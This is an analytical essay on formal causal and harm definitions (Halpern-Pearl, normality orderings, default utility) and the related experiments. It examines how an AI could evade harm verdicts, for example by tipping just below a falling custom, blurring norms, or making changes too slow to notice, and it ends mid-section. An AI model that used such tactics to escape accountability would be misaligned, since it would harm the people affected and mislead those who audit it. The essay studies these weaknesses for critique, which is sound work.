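# How an AI could shift or exploit the norms that exonerate it

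## How does a verdict of harm depend on what is normal?

A normality-based verdict is a judgment about whether an act caused harm that depends partly on what the judge considers normal. On most views, for example, a neighbour who lets someone's flowers dry out has caused no harm unless she had promised to water them. Philosophers and computer scientists have built this dependence into formal definitions of causation and harm, several of which are meant for artificial intelligence (AI). In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue that automated systems have no informal understanding of harm, so their designers and regulators need a formal definition. They also note that the European Commission's draft of the AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, while stakeholders were still asking the Commission to define the word.

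One of their examples is an AI system that reads brain scans in a hospital. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it sometimes misses an operable tumour. One patient whose tumour it missed dies. The family argues that the system harmed the patient, who would probably have lived if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy available, so the only fair comparison is with what can happen to patients under that policy, which includes missed tumours. If the hospital is right about the comparison, the system did what it normally does, the patient got what such patients normally get, and there was no harm. The two sides agree on every physical fact but disagree about the baseline, which an agent's own conduct can affect.

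### Causal models and actual causes

The formal definitions start from a causal model, which consists of variables and structural equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others. For a fire, let M be 1 if someone lights a match and 0 if not, let O be 1 if oxygen is present and 0 if not, and let F be 1 if there is a fire and 0 if not. The equation is F = min(M, O), so a fire needs both. The equation works in one direction, like an assignment in a programming language, so starting a fire some other way would not make anyone light a match. Factors outside the model, together called the context, fix the starting values. To work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, the modeller replaces the equation for that action's variable with the chosen value and recomputes the variables that depend on it.

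The simplest test of causation on such a model is the but-for test, which courts use widely in injury cases. Under this test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. The test is a good first approximation, but it fails in cases of what philosophers call preemption, where one cause acts before a backup that would have done the same damage. Because the damage would have happened anyway, the act that did it does not count as a cause under the test.

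Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, proposed a family of definitions to repair this. Beckers and colleagues use the newest member of the family, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which Halpern introduced in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). They put it in a contrastive form. Doing x rather than x′ is an actual cause of outcome o rather than o′ when three conditions hold:

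- AC1: x and o both actually happened.
- AC2: there is some set of other variables (possibly none) such that, if those variables keep the values they actually had and x changes to x′, the outcome changes to o′.
- AC3: the cause has no superfluous parts. If dropping a match is enough to satisfy the first two conditions, then "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause.

With no variables held fixed, AC2 is just the but-for test. Holding a variable fixed can change the result, as another of the paper's examples shows. An autonomous car finds a stationary car ahead of it on a highway. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, and the crash is eight seconds away. The manufacturer has given the software two options, to do nothing or to steer into the safety fence, and it steers into the fence. Bob is mildly injured. He would have been injured far worse had the car done nothing,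 so by the but-for comparison the steering left him better off. But AC2 also lets us hold fixed the actual fact that the car never hit the stationary car, and change only the steering. In that case Bob is unhurt, so under AC2 steering into the fence rather than doing nothing caused a mild injury rather than no injury.

That result may seem odd at first, since no available option on that road would have left Bob unhurt. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is the "right" one, and that the best anyone can show is that a definition is useful. He does prove that the modified definition is stricter than its two predecessors, in that anything that is part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both of the older ones. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025), a paper on algorithms for finding causes in large models, still uses Halpern-Pearl causes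 as a widely accepted baseline, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on a final definition and lists the neglect of normality among the known limitations.

### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

The match and the oxygen show why normality seemed necessary. The fire depends on both in the same way, since swapping M and O in F = min(M, O) doesn't change the equation. Yet people say that the match caused the fire and that the oxygen was a background condition. No test that uses only the equations can reproduce this distinction. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, treated this kind of failure as a serious defect in the original definition and repaired it by adding a theory of defaults. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, developed the repair into a general framework.

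They call a complete assignment of values to the variables a world. They add a normality ordering to the equations, which ranks worlds by how normal they are. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and the ranking is transitive, but some pairs of worlds may be incomparable. This means that the judge is not prepared to rank them either way, which is different from judging them equally normal. Usually, one world is more normal than another if some variables take more typical values in it and none take less typical ones. If each world has a more typical value for some variable, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them.

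A witness is an alternative world that shows an outcome depended on a candidate cause. The witness for the match is the world with oxygen, no match and no fire. The witness for the oxygen is the world with a lit match, no oxygen and no fire. Halpern and Hitchcock add a condition to the definition of a cause: a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. A world where nobody lit a match meets this condition, so the match counts as a cause. A world where the air has lost its oxygen is much less normal than the actual one, so the oxygen doesn't count. In a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the fire depends on the match and the oxygen in the same way, but the presence of oxygen is abnormal. The world without oxygen then counts as a witness, and people will readily say that the oxygen caused the fire.

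The ordering also grades causes. When several candidates have acceptable witnesses, Halpern and Hitchcock compare the most normal witness for each and expect people to favour the candidate whose witness is the most normal of these. The grades are comparative, so an act can become less of a cause because a rival has become more of one.

They used the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, not the modified one, but they expect the recipe to carry over to other definitions based on structural equations. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) suggests that it could be applied to the modified version by requiring that the alternative act, together with the facts held fixed, describe a situation that is not abnormal.

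A witness that is incomparable with the actual world does not count. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's cases, an assassin has a last-minute change of heart and leaves the poison out of a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, knowing nothing of this, adds an antidote, and the victim lives. Under the 2005 definition the antidote was a cause of survival, because it would have made the difference had there been poison, but hardly anyone accepts that. The witness is a world with poison and no antidote. It is more typical than the actual world in lacking the antidote but less typical in containing poison, so the two worlds are incomparable and the antidote is not a cause.

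The example of the dried-out flowers shows how much a causal verdict can depend on the ordering. The flowers die if the weather is hot and the neighbour does not water them. Philosophers have taken at least four positions on whether her omission is a cause, and Halpern and Hitchcock get all four from the same equation by changing the ordering. If not acting is always more normal than acting, the world where she waters the flowers is less normal than the actual one, so omissions are never causes. If the two worlds are equally normal, her omission has a witness, but the hot weather has a more normal one, so the omission is a secondary kind of cause. If the witness for the omission is as normal as the witness for the weather, both are full causes, and so are the omissions of every other neighbour on the street. If the ordering follows obligations, whether her omission is a cause depends on whether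 she had promised to water the flowers. *AUDITA* (2026), which describes a system for auditing teams of AI agents, draws on this treatment of omissions when it assigns causal weight to duties that an agent failed to carry out.

An old complaint is that norms don't belong in a theory of causation. John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause was the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis called the habit of picking one out "invidious discrimination". Halpern and Hitchcock agree with this egalitarian view about the equations, which they regard as objective, but they treat actual causation as a more specialised notion that people use after the event to assign responsibility. Hitchcock and Knobe, in *Cause and Norm* (2009), explain why people would want such a notion. A student who has just failed a test could have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the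 night before, but only the drinking is worth her attention. They argue that judgments of actual causation pick out good targets for intervention, and that normal alternatives are good targets because they are either likely to come up again or worth bringing about.

This is a decent defence, but it works only if what passes for normal really is likely or desirable. If someone has tampered with the sense of what is normal, the same habit of mind will direct attention away from what most needs changing.

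### The pen experiment

The best-known evidence that norms affect causal judgment is an experiment that Knobe and Fraser published in 2008. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take them, despite the receptionist's repeated e-mails. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pen. Each participant rated one of two statements, that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement).

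Halpern and Hitchcock report the mean as 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. The two acts were identical and the problem depended equally on both; only the rule differed. In the framework, a world where the professor leaves the pen alone is more normal than a world where the assistant does, so the professor has the better witness.

There is some doubt about the size of the effect. Hitchcock and Knobe give the means for the same experiment as 5.2 and 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Subtracting four from each to convert the scale gives −1.2 for the assistant, as it should, but 1.2 rather than 2.2 for the professor, so one of the two figures for the professor is presumably a slip. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment when they re-examined the case in *Two types of typicality*. Halpern and Hitchcock report the resulting means as 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the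 assistant, again from 1 to 7. The difference was statistically significant but clearly smaller. Since 4 is the midpoint of the scale, these participants were neutral about whether the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did.

In a variant where the professor was also allowed to take pens, his rating fell to 3.0. The assistant's rose from 2.51 to 3.53, although she did the same thing under the same rule. The professor's breach of the rule had therefore been lowering her rating in the original story.

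Researchers disagree about what these ratings measure. Some think that participants are really assigning blame, or that dislike of the professor biases their view of the causal facts. Sytsma and his co-authors hold that when people say an agent "caused" something, they usually mean that the agent is responsible for it. The dispute matters a great deal for a theory of causation but less for how an agent gets cleared, because on any of these readings the person who kept to the rules looks better when someone else involved has broken them.

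### Two kinds of norm

"Normal" has two meanings, and the pen story separates them. A statistical norm is what people usually do or what usually happens. A prescriptive norm is what ought to be done according to morality, the law, an institution's rules or the proper function of a thing. Taking pens was statistically normal for both groups, so the difference between the professor and the assistant must come from the prescriptive norm.

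Statistical norms also influence which alternatives people imagine. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a Mr Jones dies in a traffic accident on his way home. Some participants read that he had left work early that day, and others that he had taken an unusual scenic route. Asked to complete the family's thought "if only…", the first group tended to wish that he had left at his regular time, and the second that he had taken his regular road. Both groups tended to replace the unusual choice with the usual one, although neither departure from habit was wrong.

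Hitchcock and Knobe think that people combine the two kinds of norm, giving each possibility one overall degree of normality based on both what is frequent and what is right. People do this because each is a rough guide to the other. They expect others to do the sensible thing, and they suspect that something many people do cannot be very bad. Halpern and Hitchcock give an example of this going wrong: less than a century ago, schools often forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, having inferred that everyone should be right-handed because most people are.

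If people blend statistical norms with their sense of what is acceptable, an agent that makes a practice more common will also make it seem somewhat more acceptable. This is one reason to worry about an agent that can change how common a practice is. Sytsma and his co-authors also ask whether people go by what is typical of the individual or of the population the individual belongs to, which is unsettled. This matters because an agent has far more control over its own habits than over everyone else's.

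### Measuring harm against a default utility

In the framework of Halpern and Hitchcock norms affect whether an act was a cause. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern bring them in at a different point. They take the modified Halpern-Pearl definition without a normality ordering, and put the norm into a number: the default utility, d, which is the level of wellbeing a person is due. Their model adds to the causal equations an outcome variable, a utility for each outcome, and d. An act harms a person when two conditions hold:

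- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below d.
- H2: the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than another with higher utility.

H1 is meant to separate harming from merely failing to benefit, a distinction that had troubled earlier accounts. In the stock example, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so H2 holds. But nothing entitles Robin to golf clubs, so d is the utility of having none, H1 fails, and there is no harm. Beckers and colleagues then consider a version in which Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddy for years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. Now d is plausibly the utility of having the clubs, and keeping them is a harm. Batman's own record of giving raised d in this version. If he had never given Robin clubs, he could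 keep them every year without harming him.

In *Quantifying Harm*, a companion work, the same authors attach an amount to the verdict. Where an act rather than some alternative caused the actual outcome,

harm = max(0, min(d, u(alternative)) − u(actual))

and the harm of the act overall is the largest value that any such alternative yields. The inner minimum has two jobs. It caps the comparison at d, so that withholding a benefit beyond what the person is due adds nothing. It also caps it at what the alternative would have delivered. Some diseases allow only temporary relief, and a successful operation that leaves the patient below normal health is not a harm if nothing else would have done better.

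Suppose that for Bob in the autonomous car, being unhurt has utility 1, the mild injury 0.5 and the severe injury 0. If d is 1, the harm of steering into the fence is 0.5. The definition of harm has an optional third condition for cases like this, H3, under which an act is not a "strict" harm if the alternative would have left the person worse off. The manufacturer could therefore say that its car harmed Bob and was justified in doing so.

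The verdict in the hospital dispute also depends on the value of d. Suppose living has utility 1, dying has utility 0, and surgery would have saved the patient. If patients are due a correct reading, d is 1 and the missed tumour is a harm of 1. If a patient with an overlooked tumour is due only what the policy delivers to such patients, d is 0, H1 fails and the harm is 0. The system's actions and the patient's outcome are the same in both calculations. The choice of d matters in the same way where custom sets it, as with the percentage that diners usually tip.

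The default can also change which act does the least harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor choosing between a medication that keeps a patient stable, with utility 0.5, and an operation that restores full health but kills with a small probability p. If the patient regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, the default d is 1. The medication then does a harm of 0.5, the operation has an expected harm of p, and a doctor who wants to minimise harm will operate. But if the patient has been on the medication long enough to get used to it, 0.5 may be a reasonable default. The medication's harm then drops to zero, the operation's expected harm is 0.5p, and the doctor should continue the medication. Beckers and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it may be one for that patient, but it also means that getting used to a worse condition removes the harm of being kept in it.

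### Measuring harm against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, had proposed a different baseline shortly before. They compare what the agent did with a default action, such as giving no treatment, giving a placebo or following a clinical guideline. The harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, averaged over what might have happened given everything observed, with cases where the person would have been worse off counted as zero. No fixed level of wellbeing enters into it. (They also have a version that counts only harm arriving by chosen causal routes, which separates an act's direct harm from its total harm.)

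Their main example shows how much the two methods can differ. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way, 80 per cent survive. Richens and colleagues use "no treatment" as the default action. Treatment 1 then harms nobody, since everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10 per cent of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without treatment.

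Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at being cured and include every alternative in the comparison. They find that Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent of patients, the ones whose deaths it caused. Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent, because it fails in 40 per cent of patients, half of those die, and Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of those who died. Both methods favour Treatment 1. But if the default action is to give no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, which they consider unacceptable.

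Their general objection is that a default action can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the guideline and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guideline is the default action, the harm is zero by definition, because the doctor's act is being compared with itself. Richens and colleagues answer that this misreads the default action, which is a point of comparison and implies no approval. It is trivially true, they argue, that an action is no worse than itself. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient obviously wants a comparison with not taking it, so the default action for that question should be no treatment.

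The reply is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on whoever chooses the comparison. A hospital that wants to clear its doctor will pick the guideline. Work on AI safety requires a similar choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which examines what an observer can infer about an AI's future conduct from its past conduct, defines the harm of a decision relative to a baseline decision, which someone has to choose.

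### Who sets the default

None of these papers gives a rule for setting the baseline. Beckers and colleagues write that many factors can go into a good default and that they "do not give a general recipe". Reasonable people disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain does harm, and Beckers and colleagues can explain the disagreement as a choice between two values of the default, d. They call this flexibility "a feature of our account". Richens and colleagues, who disagree with them on most other points, also call the freedom to choose the comparison "a feature rather than a fault". Halpern and Hitchcock leave it to psychologists and philosophers to establish which norms affect causal judgment and which ones should.

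Besides the default, the modeller chooses which options the car had. Bob, in the autonomous car, says he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the modeller includes "alert the driver" among those options and believes Bob, the crash into the fence becomes a strict harm and the manufacturer loses its excuse.

Halpern and Hitchcock insist that people can defend and criticise a choice of norms on rational grounds, and that a lawyer who relied on a norm in court would have to argue for it. Making defaults explicit is meant to bring such arguments into the open, which is better than having the hospital and the family argue from different unstated defaults. But this approach assumes that the norm already exists and that the conduct on trial has not shaped it. If the AI system under examination reads most of the scans in the country, a lawyer who points to what hospitals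 usually do is largely pointing to what that system does.

### Shifting a norm and exploiting one

Besides behaving well, an agent facing a normality-based verdict can influence it in two broad ways. It can shift the norm, so that an act that would have counted as harmful no longer does, or it can exploit the norm by leaving it unchanged and arranging events so that the norm exonerates the agent.

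Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a small case of norm shifting in a footnote. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked them about a neighbour who has agreed to water the flowers but whom everyone knows to be unreliable. Does her reputation weaken the judgment that she caused the flowers to die, and if so, can people escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence? Their hunch is that she is just as much to blame morally, but that people may see her as less of a cause because they will assign part of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for relying on her. Her promise still holds, but lowering people's expectations of her may be enough to change their causal verdict.

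Richens and colleagues raise a similar problem. A thief takes a sum K from Bob, who has one dollar, and a kind colleague then gives Bob K. Bob ends where he began, so if the default d is one dollar, H1 fails and the theft does not count as harm. To count it as harm, the modeller would have to raise d to at least 1 + K, so the default would grow with the size of the theft. They say that, in general, d should not depend on what the agent did. They object to a modeller adjusting d after the fact to get the desired answer, but the requirement applies just as directly to an agent whose conduct changes d in the world.

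In the pen example, an assistant who has noticed that people blame professors for shortages could exploit this by taking pens only when a professor is taking them too. She breaks no rule, and she changes neither the rule that professors should buy their own pens nor how common pen-taking is. Yet when the pens run out, the experiment's ratings suggest that people will see her as less of a cause than if she had taken the same pen alongside someone who was allowed one.

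We can tell the two apart by judging the agent's conduct by the norms that held before it acted. If the act counts as harmful under the old default or the old normality ordering but not under the new one, the agent has shifted a norm. If the act doesn't count as harmful even under the old standard, because of who else was involved or what else was about to happen, any fault lies in what the standard permits. Restoring the old default would undo what the unreliable neighbour achieved, but it wouldn't change the verdict on the assistant.

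## How does a harmful practice escape the verdict by becoming common?

An unreliable neighbour lowers people's expectations only of herself. When many people or systems take up a harmful practice, they lower expectations of everyone who might engage in it, and at some point none of them counts as causing harm under the formal definitions. In Beckers and colleagues' framework, the default utility d falls until the victim's utility is no longer below it, and condition H1 fails. In Halpern and Hitchcock's framework, the normality ordering changes until a world in which the agent refrains is less normal than what actually happened. That world can then no longer serve as a witness, so the act is no longer a cause. None of this requires the agent to behave any better, and it leaves the victim no better off.

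### Tipping below a falling custom

Tipping is a convenient test case because custom largely settles what a waiter is due. Beckers and colleagues note that a diner in the United States who leaves no tip harms the waiter, whose income depends heavily on tips and who almost always gets one. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, d is the utility of getting no tip, so the same diner does no harm. The causal equations and the utilities are the same in both places.

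In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues put numbers on this example. The bill is $100 and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so a custom of tipping 20 per cent makes d 0.2. The diner, Alice, has only $5 in cash. If she leaves all $5, she does no harm, because she could not have given the waiter more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.04.

Suppose an AI system pays restaurant bills for its users and always has enough money for any tip, so it can't use Alice's excuse. The harm of a tip is then the amount by which the waiter's utility falls short of d. A $10 tip gives the waiter the same money whatever the custom, but it does a harm of 0.10 when custom is 20 per cent and 0.02 when custom is 12 per cent. When custom is 10 per cent, the harm is 0 because the waiter's utility is no longer below d.

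In the next case, the customary tip falls by one percentage point per bill, from 20 per cent to 10, and the AI always tips one point below it. This example does not address whether an AI could cause such a fall. The table compares the harm measured against the current custom with the harm measured against the original one.

| Bill | Custom | AI's tip | Harm by current custom | Harm by original custom |
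|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $19 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 19% | $18 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 15% | $14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 10% | $9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| All eleven | | $154 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

Over the eleven bills, the waiters receive $154 instead of the $220 they would have received under the original custom. Only $11 of the $66 shortfall registers as harm. The gap widens with each bill. After n bills, the registered harm is 0.01 × n, while the harm measured against the original custom is 0.01 × n(n + 1)/2.

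Staying close to custom greatly reduces the AI's registered harm. If the AI had tipped $9 from the start while custom fell in the same way, the registered harm would have been 0.66 out of 1.21, or a little over half. Because it lowers its tips gradually, the registered harm is only a sixth. An AI that matched the falling custom exactly would have no registered harm, although its waiters would still receive $55 less than under the original custom.

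The figure of 0.66 isn't the "true" harm, though, because customs change for good reasons as well as bad ones. If restaurants had raised wages while tips fell, a 10 per cent tip might be fair, and measuring against the original custom would overstate the harm. In this model the waiter's utility depends only on the tip, so the result is the same whether the waiter got a raise or just became poorer.

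One could still argue for keeping d at 0.2. The American waiter had a claim to a tip both because he almost always got one and because he depended on it. If the custom declines, only the first reason weakens, since his rent stays the same. The definition allows a modeller to set d by what the waiter needs but doesn't require it, and a program that estimated d from what diners usually leave would keep lowering d as tips fell.

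Lower expectations can also turn a harm into a benefit. Beckers and colleagues define benefit symmetrically to harm, as utility above a default, and allow a range of outcomes between the two that count as neither. If that range shrinks to a single value, a $15 tip is a harm of 0.05 when custom is 20 per cent and a benefit of 0.05 when custom is 10 per cent. After the customary tip had declined for long enough, an AI could restore part of what waiters had lost and get credit for generosity.

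Their safeguard for groups has a similar weakness. When they add up harm across a population, they impose a penalty if the average harm to a group identified in advance exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. But each person in the model has their own default utility. Suppose that for years every paying system has tipped the waiters of one poor district 10 per cent and everyone else 20. If the modeller sets d by local custom, the district's waiters suffer no harm and the penalty doesn't apply. If d were 0.2 for everyone, the average harm to these waiters would be 0.10 per bill.

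### Getting used to harm and risk

A default can fall without anyone else's behaviour changing. In the medication example from *Quantifying Harm*, the patient's own habituation lowers d from 1 to 0.5, and the less harmful choice switches from the operation to the medication. (The sentence that states this result contains a slip: it labels both treatments X = 1, which is the medication, where the second label should be X = 0, the surgery.)

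We can work out when the switch happens. The medication leaves the patient at 0.5, so for defaults between 0.5 and 1 its harm is d − 0.5. The operation kills with probability p, so its expected harm is p × d. The two are equal when d = 0.5/(1 − p), which for a 10 per cent risk of death is about 0.56. (Strictly, Beckers and colleagues' formula also caps each comparison at what the other treatment would have delivered. This changes both harms but not the point where they cross.)

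So the patient has to get used to nearly all of the loss before the recommendation changes, but the calculated harm starts falling much sooner. At a default of 0.6, the doctor should still operate, but the harm of continuing the medication has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1. Expected utility stays at 0.9 for the operation and 0.5 for the medication, whatever the default. The patient may well be right to settle for a safe and tolerable life. But it is awkward that the doctor who prescribed the medication also caused the habituation that now excuses it.

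People also get used to risks, which can lower the registered harm even if d doesn't change. Beckers and colleagues describe a manufacturer choosing how fast its driverless cars should go. One trip in a million ends in a fatal accident at the speed limit, compared with one in two million at 80 per cent of the limit. A quick, safe trip has utility 1, a slower safe trip 0.9 and death −1,000,000. With d at 1, driving at the limit has an expected harm of about 0.5 per trip, because only the faster car crashes on one trip in two million. Driving slowly has an expected harm of about 0.1, because of the lost time. The slower policy therefore does less harm, but most people prefer the faster one even after hearing the accident figures.

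To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues apply a weighting function to the probabilities before adding up the harm. People tend to underweight small risks that they know from experience, so the weight for one in two million can be 0. The expected harm of driving at the limit then drops from 0.5 to 0, so the faster policy ranks higher.

Beckers and colleagues use the same idea to explain a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, so five deaths are expected. The risk hardly seems to matter if it comes from driving out to buy headache pills, but it seems dreadful if it comes from a poisonous gas in the city. The explanation is plausible as psychology, but it would be a poor standard for judging an agent that can make a risk familiar by exposing people to it every day. They themselves mention Gerd Gigerenzer's observation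 that many Americans drove instead of flying after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and that more people died as a result.

### When refraining becomes abnormal

Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering affects whether the agent caused anything at all. Suppose a waiter misses his rent if and only if the AI tips short and the restaurant has a quiet week, and both happen. The witness for the AI's tip is the world with a full tip, a quiet week and no missed rent. It differs from the actual world only in the tip and the tip's effect on the rent. Halpern and Hitchcock treat an effect as typical when it follows from its causes in the usual way, so which world is more normal depends on whether a short or a full tip is typical.

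While short tips are unusual, the witness is more normal than the actual world, and the AI's tip is a cause. If short and full tips are equally usual, the two worlds are equally normal. The AI's tip is still a cause, because a witness only has to be at least as normal as the actual world, but an unusually quiet week now has the better witness, so people should name it as the cause. Once short tips are more usual than full ones, the witness is less normal than the actual world, and the AI's tip is not a cause. The harm formula's result declines smoothly as the customary tip falls, whereas this verdict can change from cause to non-cause at a single step.

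The AI may not even have to make the practice common. A witness that is incomparable with the actual world doesn't count either, and Halpern and Hitchcock say that worlds may be incomparable when different kinds of normality are involved or when the judge is comparing the behaviour of different agents. Perhaps short tips are usual among AI systems and unusual among human diners. If the judge won't say whether a full tip is at least as normal as a short one, the AI is cleared, so it only needs to make the norm unclear.

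An anonymous referee of Halpern and Hitchcock's paper worried that, on their account, a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never count as a cause. A harmful practice that everyone has adopted fits this description. Halpern and Hitchcock don't dispute the consequence. They reply, as they do to Mill and Lewis, that the objective facts are in the equations.

The reply is right that R = min(T, Q) holds however common short tips become, and that anyone who consults the equation can see that a full tip would have saved the rent. But people assign responsibility by actual causes. A practice that no longer counts as an actual cause is therefore missing from the list a court or an auditor would normally start from, and its presence in the equations helps only if someone goes back to them.

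The same worry applies to a single agent. Jonathan Livengood asked whether a neighbour could excuse herself by cultivating a reputation for negligence. If the normality ordering follows what people expect of her, the world in which she waters the flowers is less normal than the one in which she lets them die, so her omission is not a cause. Her promise supports the opposite ordering, and the framework leaves the judge to decide which should prevail. Halpern and Hitchcock say that settling such a case takes both experiments and normative argument, and Livengood later helped run the experiments.

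### Do people excuse what is common?

Some evidence supports the idea that rare causes stand out. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* reviews experiments in which an outcome needs two causes together and people tend to pick the less frequent one. They choose lightning over dry leaves, for example, as the cause of a forest fire. The paper also cites a study by Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick, who found that people do not regard a factor as a cause if it is always present, as oxygen nearly always is.

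One explanation comes from a measure of causal strength that Thomas Icard and colleagues proposed. Let c be how often the act occurs and a how often the other necessary condition occurs. The measure combines how necessary the act was with how reliably it would have produced the outcome. Without the act there is no outcome, so its necessity is 1, with a weight of 1 − c. With the act, the outcome follows only if the other condition is also present, so its sufficiency is a, with a weight of c. This gives

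strength = 1 − c + ac.

(Woodward says at one point that this increases as the act becomes more common, but the formula gives a decrease, and his argument depends on a decrease.) If the restaurant is quiet half the time, a is 0.5. The strength of the short tip then falls from 0.95 when one tip in ten is short to 0.55 when nine in ten are. It never goes below 0.5, so the spread of the practice weakens the AI's role without removing it. If the restaurant is always quiet, a is 1 and the strength stays at 1 however common short tips become. On this measure, the AI benefits from the spread of the practice only when the harm also depends on something that varies, whereas under the normality ordering it would be cleared either way.

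Woodward stresses that some causal judgments don't depend on frequency. Whether poison killed a particular person has nothing to do with how often people take poison. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, people say that Suzy's rock broke it, and he expects them to say so whether or not she often throws rocks. Unpublished experiments with simulated collisions support him. Participants rate the rock that hits first near the top of the scale and the late one near zero, and frequency has no effect. Being common is therefore unlikely to protect a practice much if it does its damage this directly.

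A more serious difficulty for the simple view, that people judge unusual acts to be more causal, is that "usual" can mean typical of the population or typical of the agent. In *Two types of typicality*, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose separated the two meanings in six studies, all variations on the pen story, with 1,675 participants in total.

There was reason to doubt the existing evidence. Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby had changed the story so that assistants did not usually take pens, expecting participants to rate the assistant as more of a cause. Her rating did not change significantly. They found a difference in the professor's rating, but only by comparing their own participants with Knobe and Fraser's after the fact. The two groups were students in different countries, and one had only 18 members.

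In the first new study, 151 people read versions in which pen-taking was usual or unusual for professors or for assistants. Whether it was usual made no significant difference to who they thought had caused the problem. The researchers wondered whether the rule about who could take pens was masking an effect, so they removed the rule and repeated the study with 183 people. The average ratings for usual and unusual behaviour were nearly identical.

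The agent's own habits had the opposite effect from the one the simple view predicts. People rated someone who regularly took pens as more of a cause than someone who rarely did. In one version, Professor Smith broke the rule and acted out of character, while John, the assistant, had permission and did what he always did. On the simple view, both facts should have made Smith more of a cause, but participants rated John as significantly more of a cause.

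In the original story, several hours pass between the taking of the pens and the problem, so readers might have assumed that a habitual pen-taker came back for more. The result held when the researchers rewrote the story to close this gap. In the last and largest study, 760 people each read one of 16 versions that varied both kinds of typicality for both characters. Again, the agent's habits raised the ratings, but the population's habits had no effect.

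Sytsma and his co-authors had predicted this pattern. They think "everybody was doing it" may explain someone's behaviour but doesn't make the person less responsible. A bad habit makes an eventual accident more likely, so a habitual jaywalker who causes a crash seems more to blame than a one-time jaywalker who causes one. The prediction applies to agents who could reasonably be expected to know their behaviour might end badly.

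This suggests that cultivating a reputation for negligence, as in Livengood's question, would backfire by making the neighbour seem more of a cause of the dead flowers. The experiments didn't quite test her case, however, because nobody in the pen story knowingly relied on an unreliable person. Halpern and Hitchcock suspected that some of the responsibility would shift to the homeowner who did, and that may still be true.

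### Later experiments

*Following the FAD*, by the same three researchers (Livengood, Sytsma and Rose), reaches a more radical conclusion with a different story. A company computer crashes if two people log in at once. Lauren has permission to log in and Jane doesn't. Both log in, and the computer crashes. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave an average of 5.21 to the statement that Jane caused the crash and 2.42 to the same statement about Lauren. When the researchers removed the company's policy from the story, the average was 2.70 for both women.

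On their reading, Halpern and Hitchcock's theory predicts that without the policy both women are causes, since logging in was no more normal for either of them than not logging in. Participants tended to say that neither was a cause. Livengood and colleagues suggest dropping typicality from the theory and keeping only norms about what people should or shouldn't do. If they are right, making a practice common largely doesn't affect whether people call it a cause. People may already hesitate to call an act a cause when no rule forbids it, and if a rule does forbid it, making the act common does not repeal the rule. I would not extend the result to every harm, since the crash needed two people and neither knew about the other.

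In *Oops, I did it again*, Kirfel and Lagnado report two experiments in which people also judged agents who acted frequently to be more causally responsible for the outcome than agents who acted rarely. Whether a moral norm was introduced earlier or later in the story made no difference, which suggests that people don't judge a habit more leniently because it predates the rule against it.

The simple view still has defenders, and the same two psychologists have supplied some of their evidence. In *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states*, Kirfel and Lagnado (2021) call it a prominent finding that when two agents jointly cause an outcome, people see the one who acted atypically as more of a cause. *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* treats it as widely known that immoral and improbable events affect causal judgments, but as an open question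 whether one mechanism explains both effects.

These findings are hard to reconcile, but what the agents knew may help explain them, as the title of the 2021 paper implies. Someone who acts out of character may know that the act could combine badly with what others usually do, and someone with a bad habit may have had many chances to learn its consequences. If knowledge is what matters, an AI system that keeps records of its own results would have trouble excusing its conduct as routine.

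### Changes too slow to notice

In the tipping example, observers saw every tip and compared it with the current custom, so the AI kept its registered harm low by staying close to that custom as it fell. If observers also fail to notice slow changes, the AI gains a second advantage.

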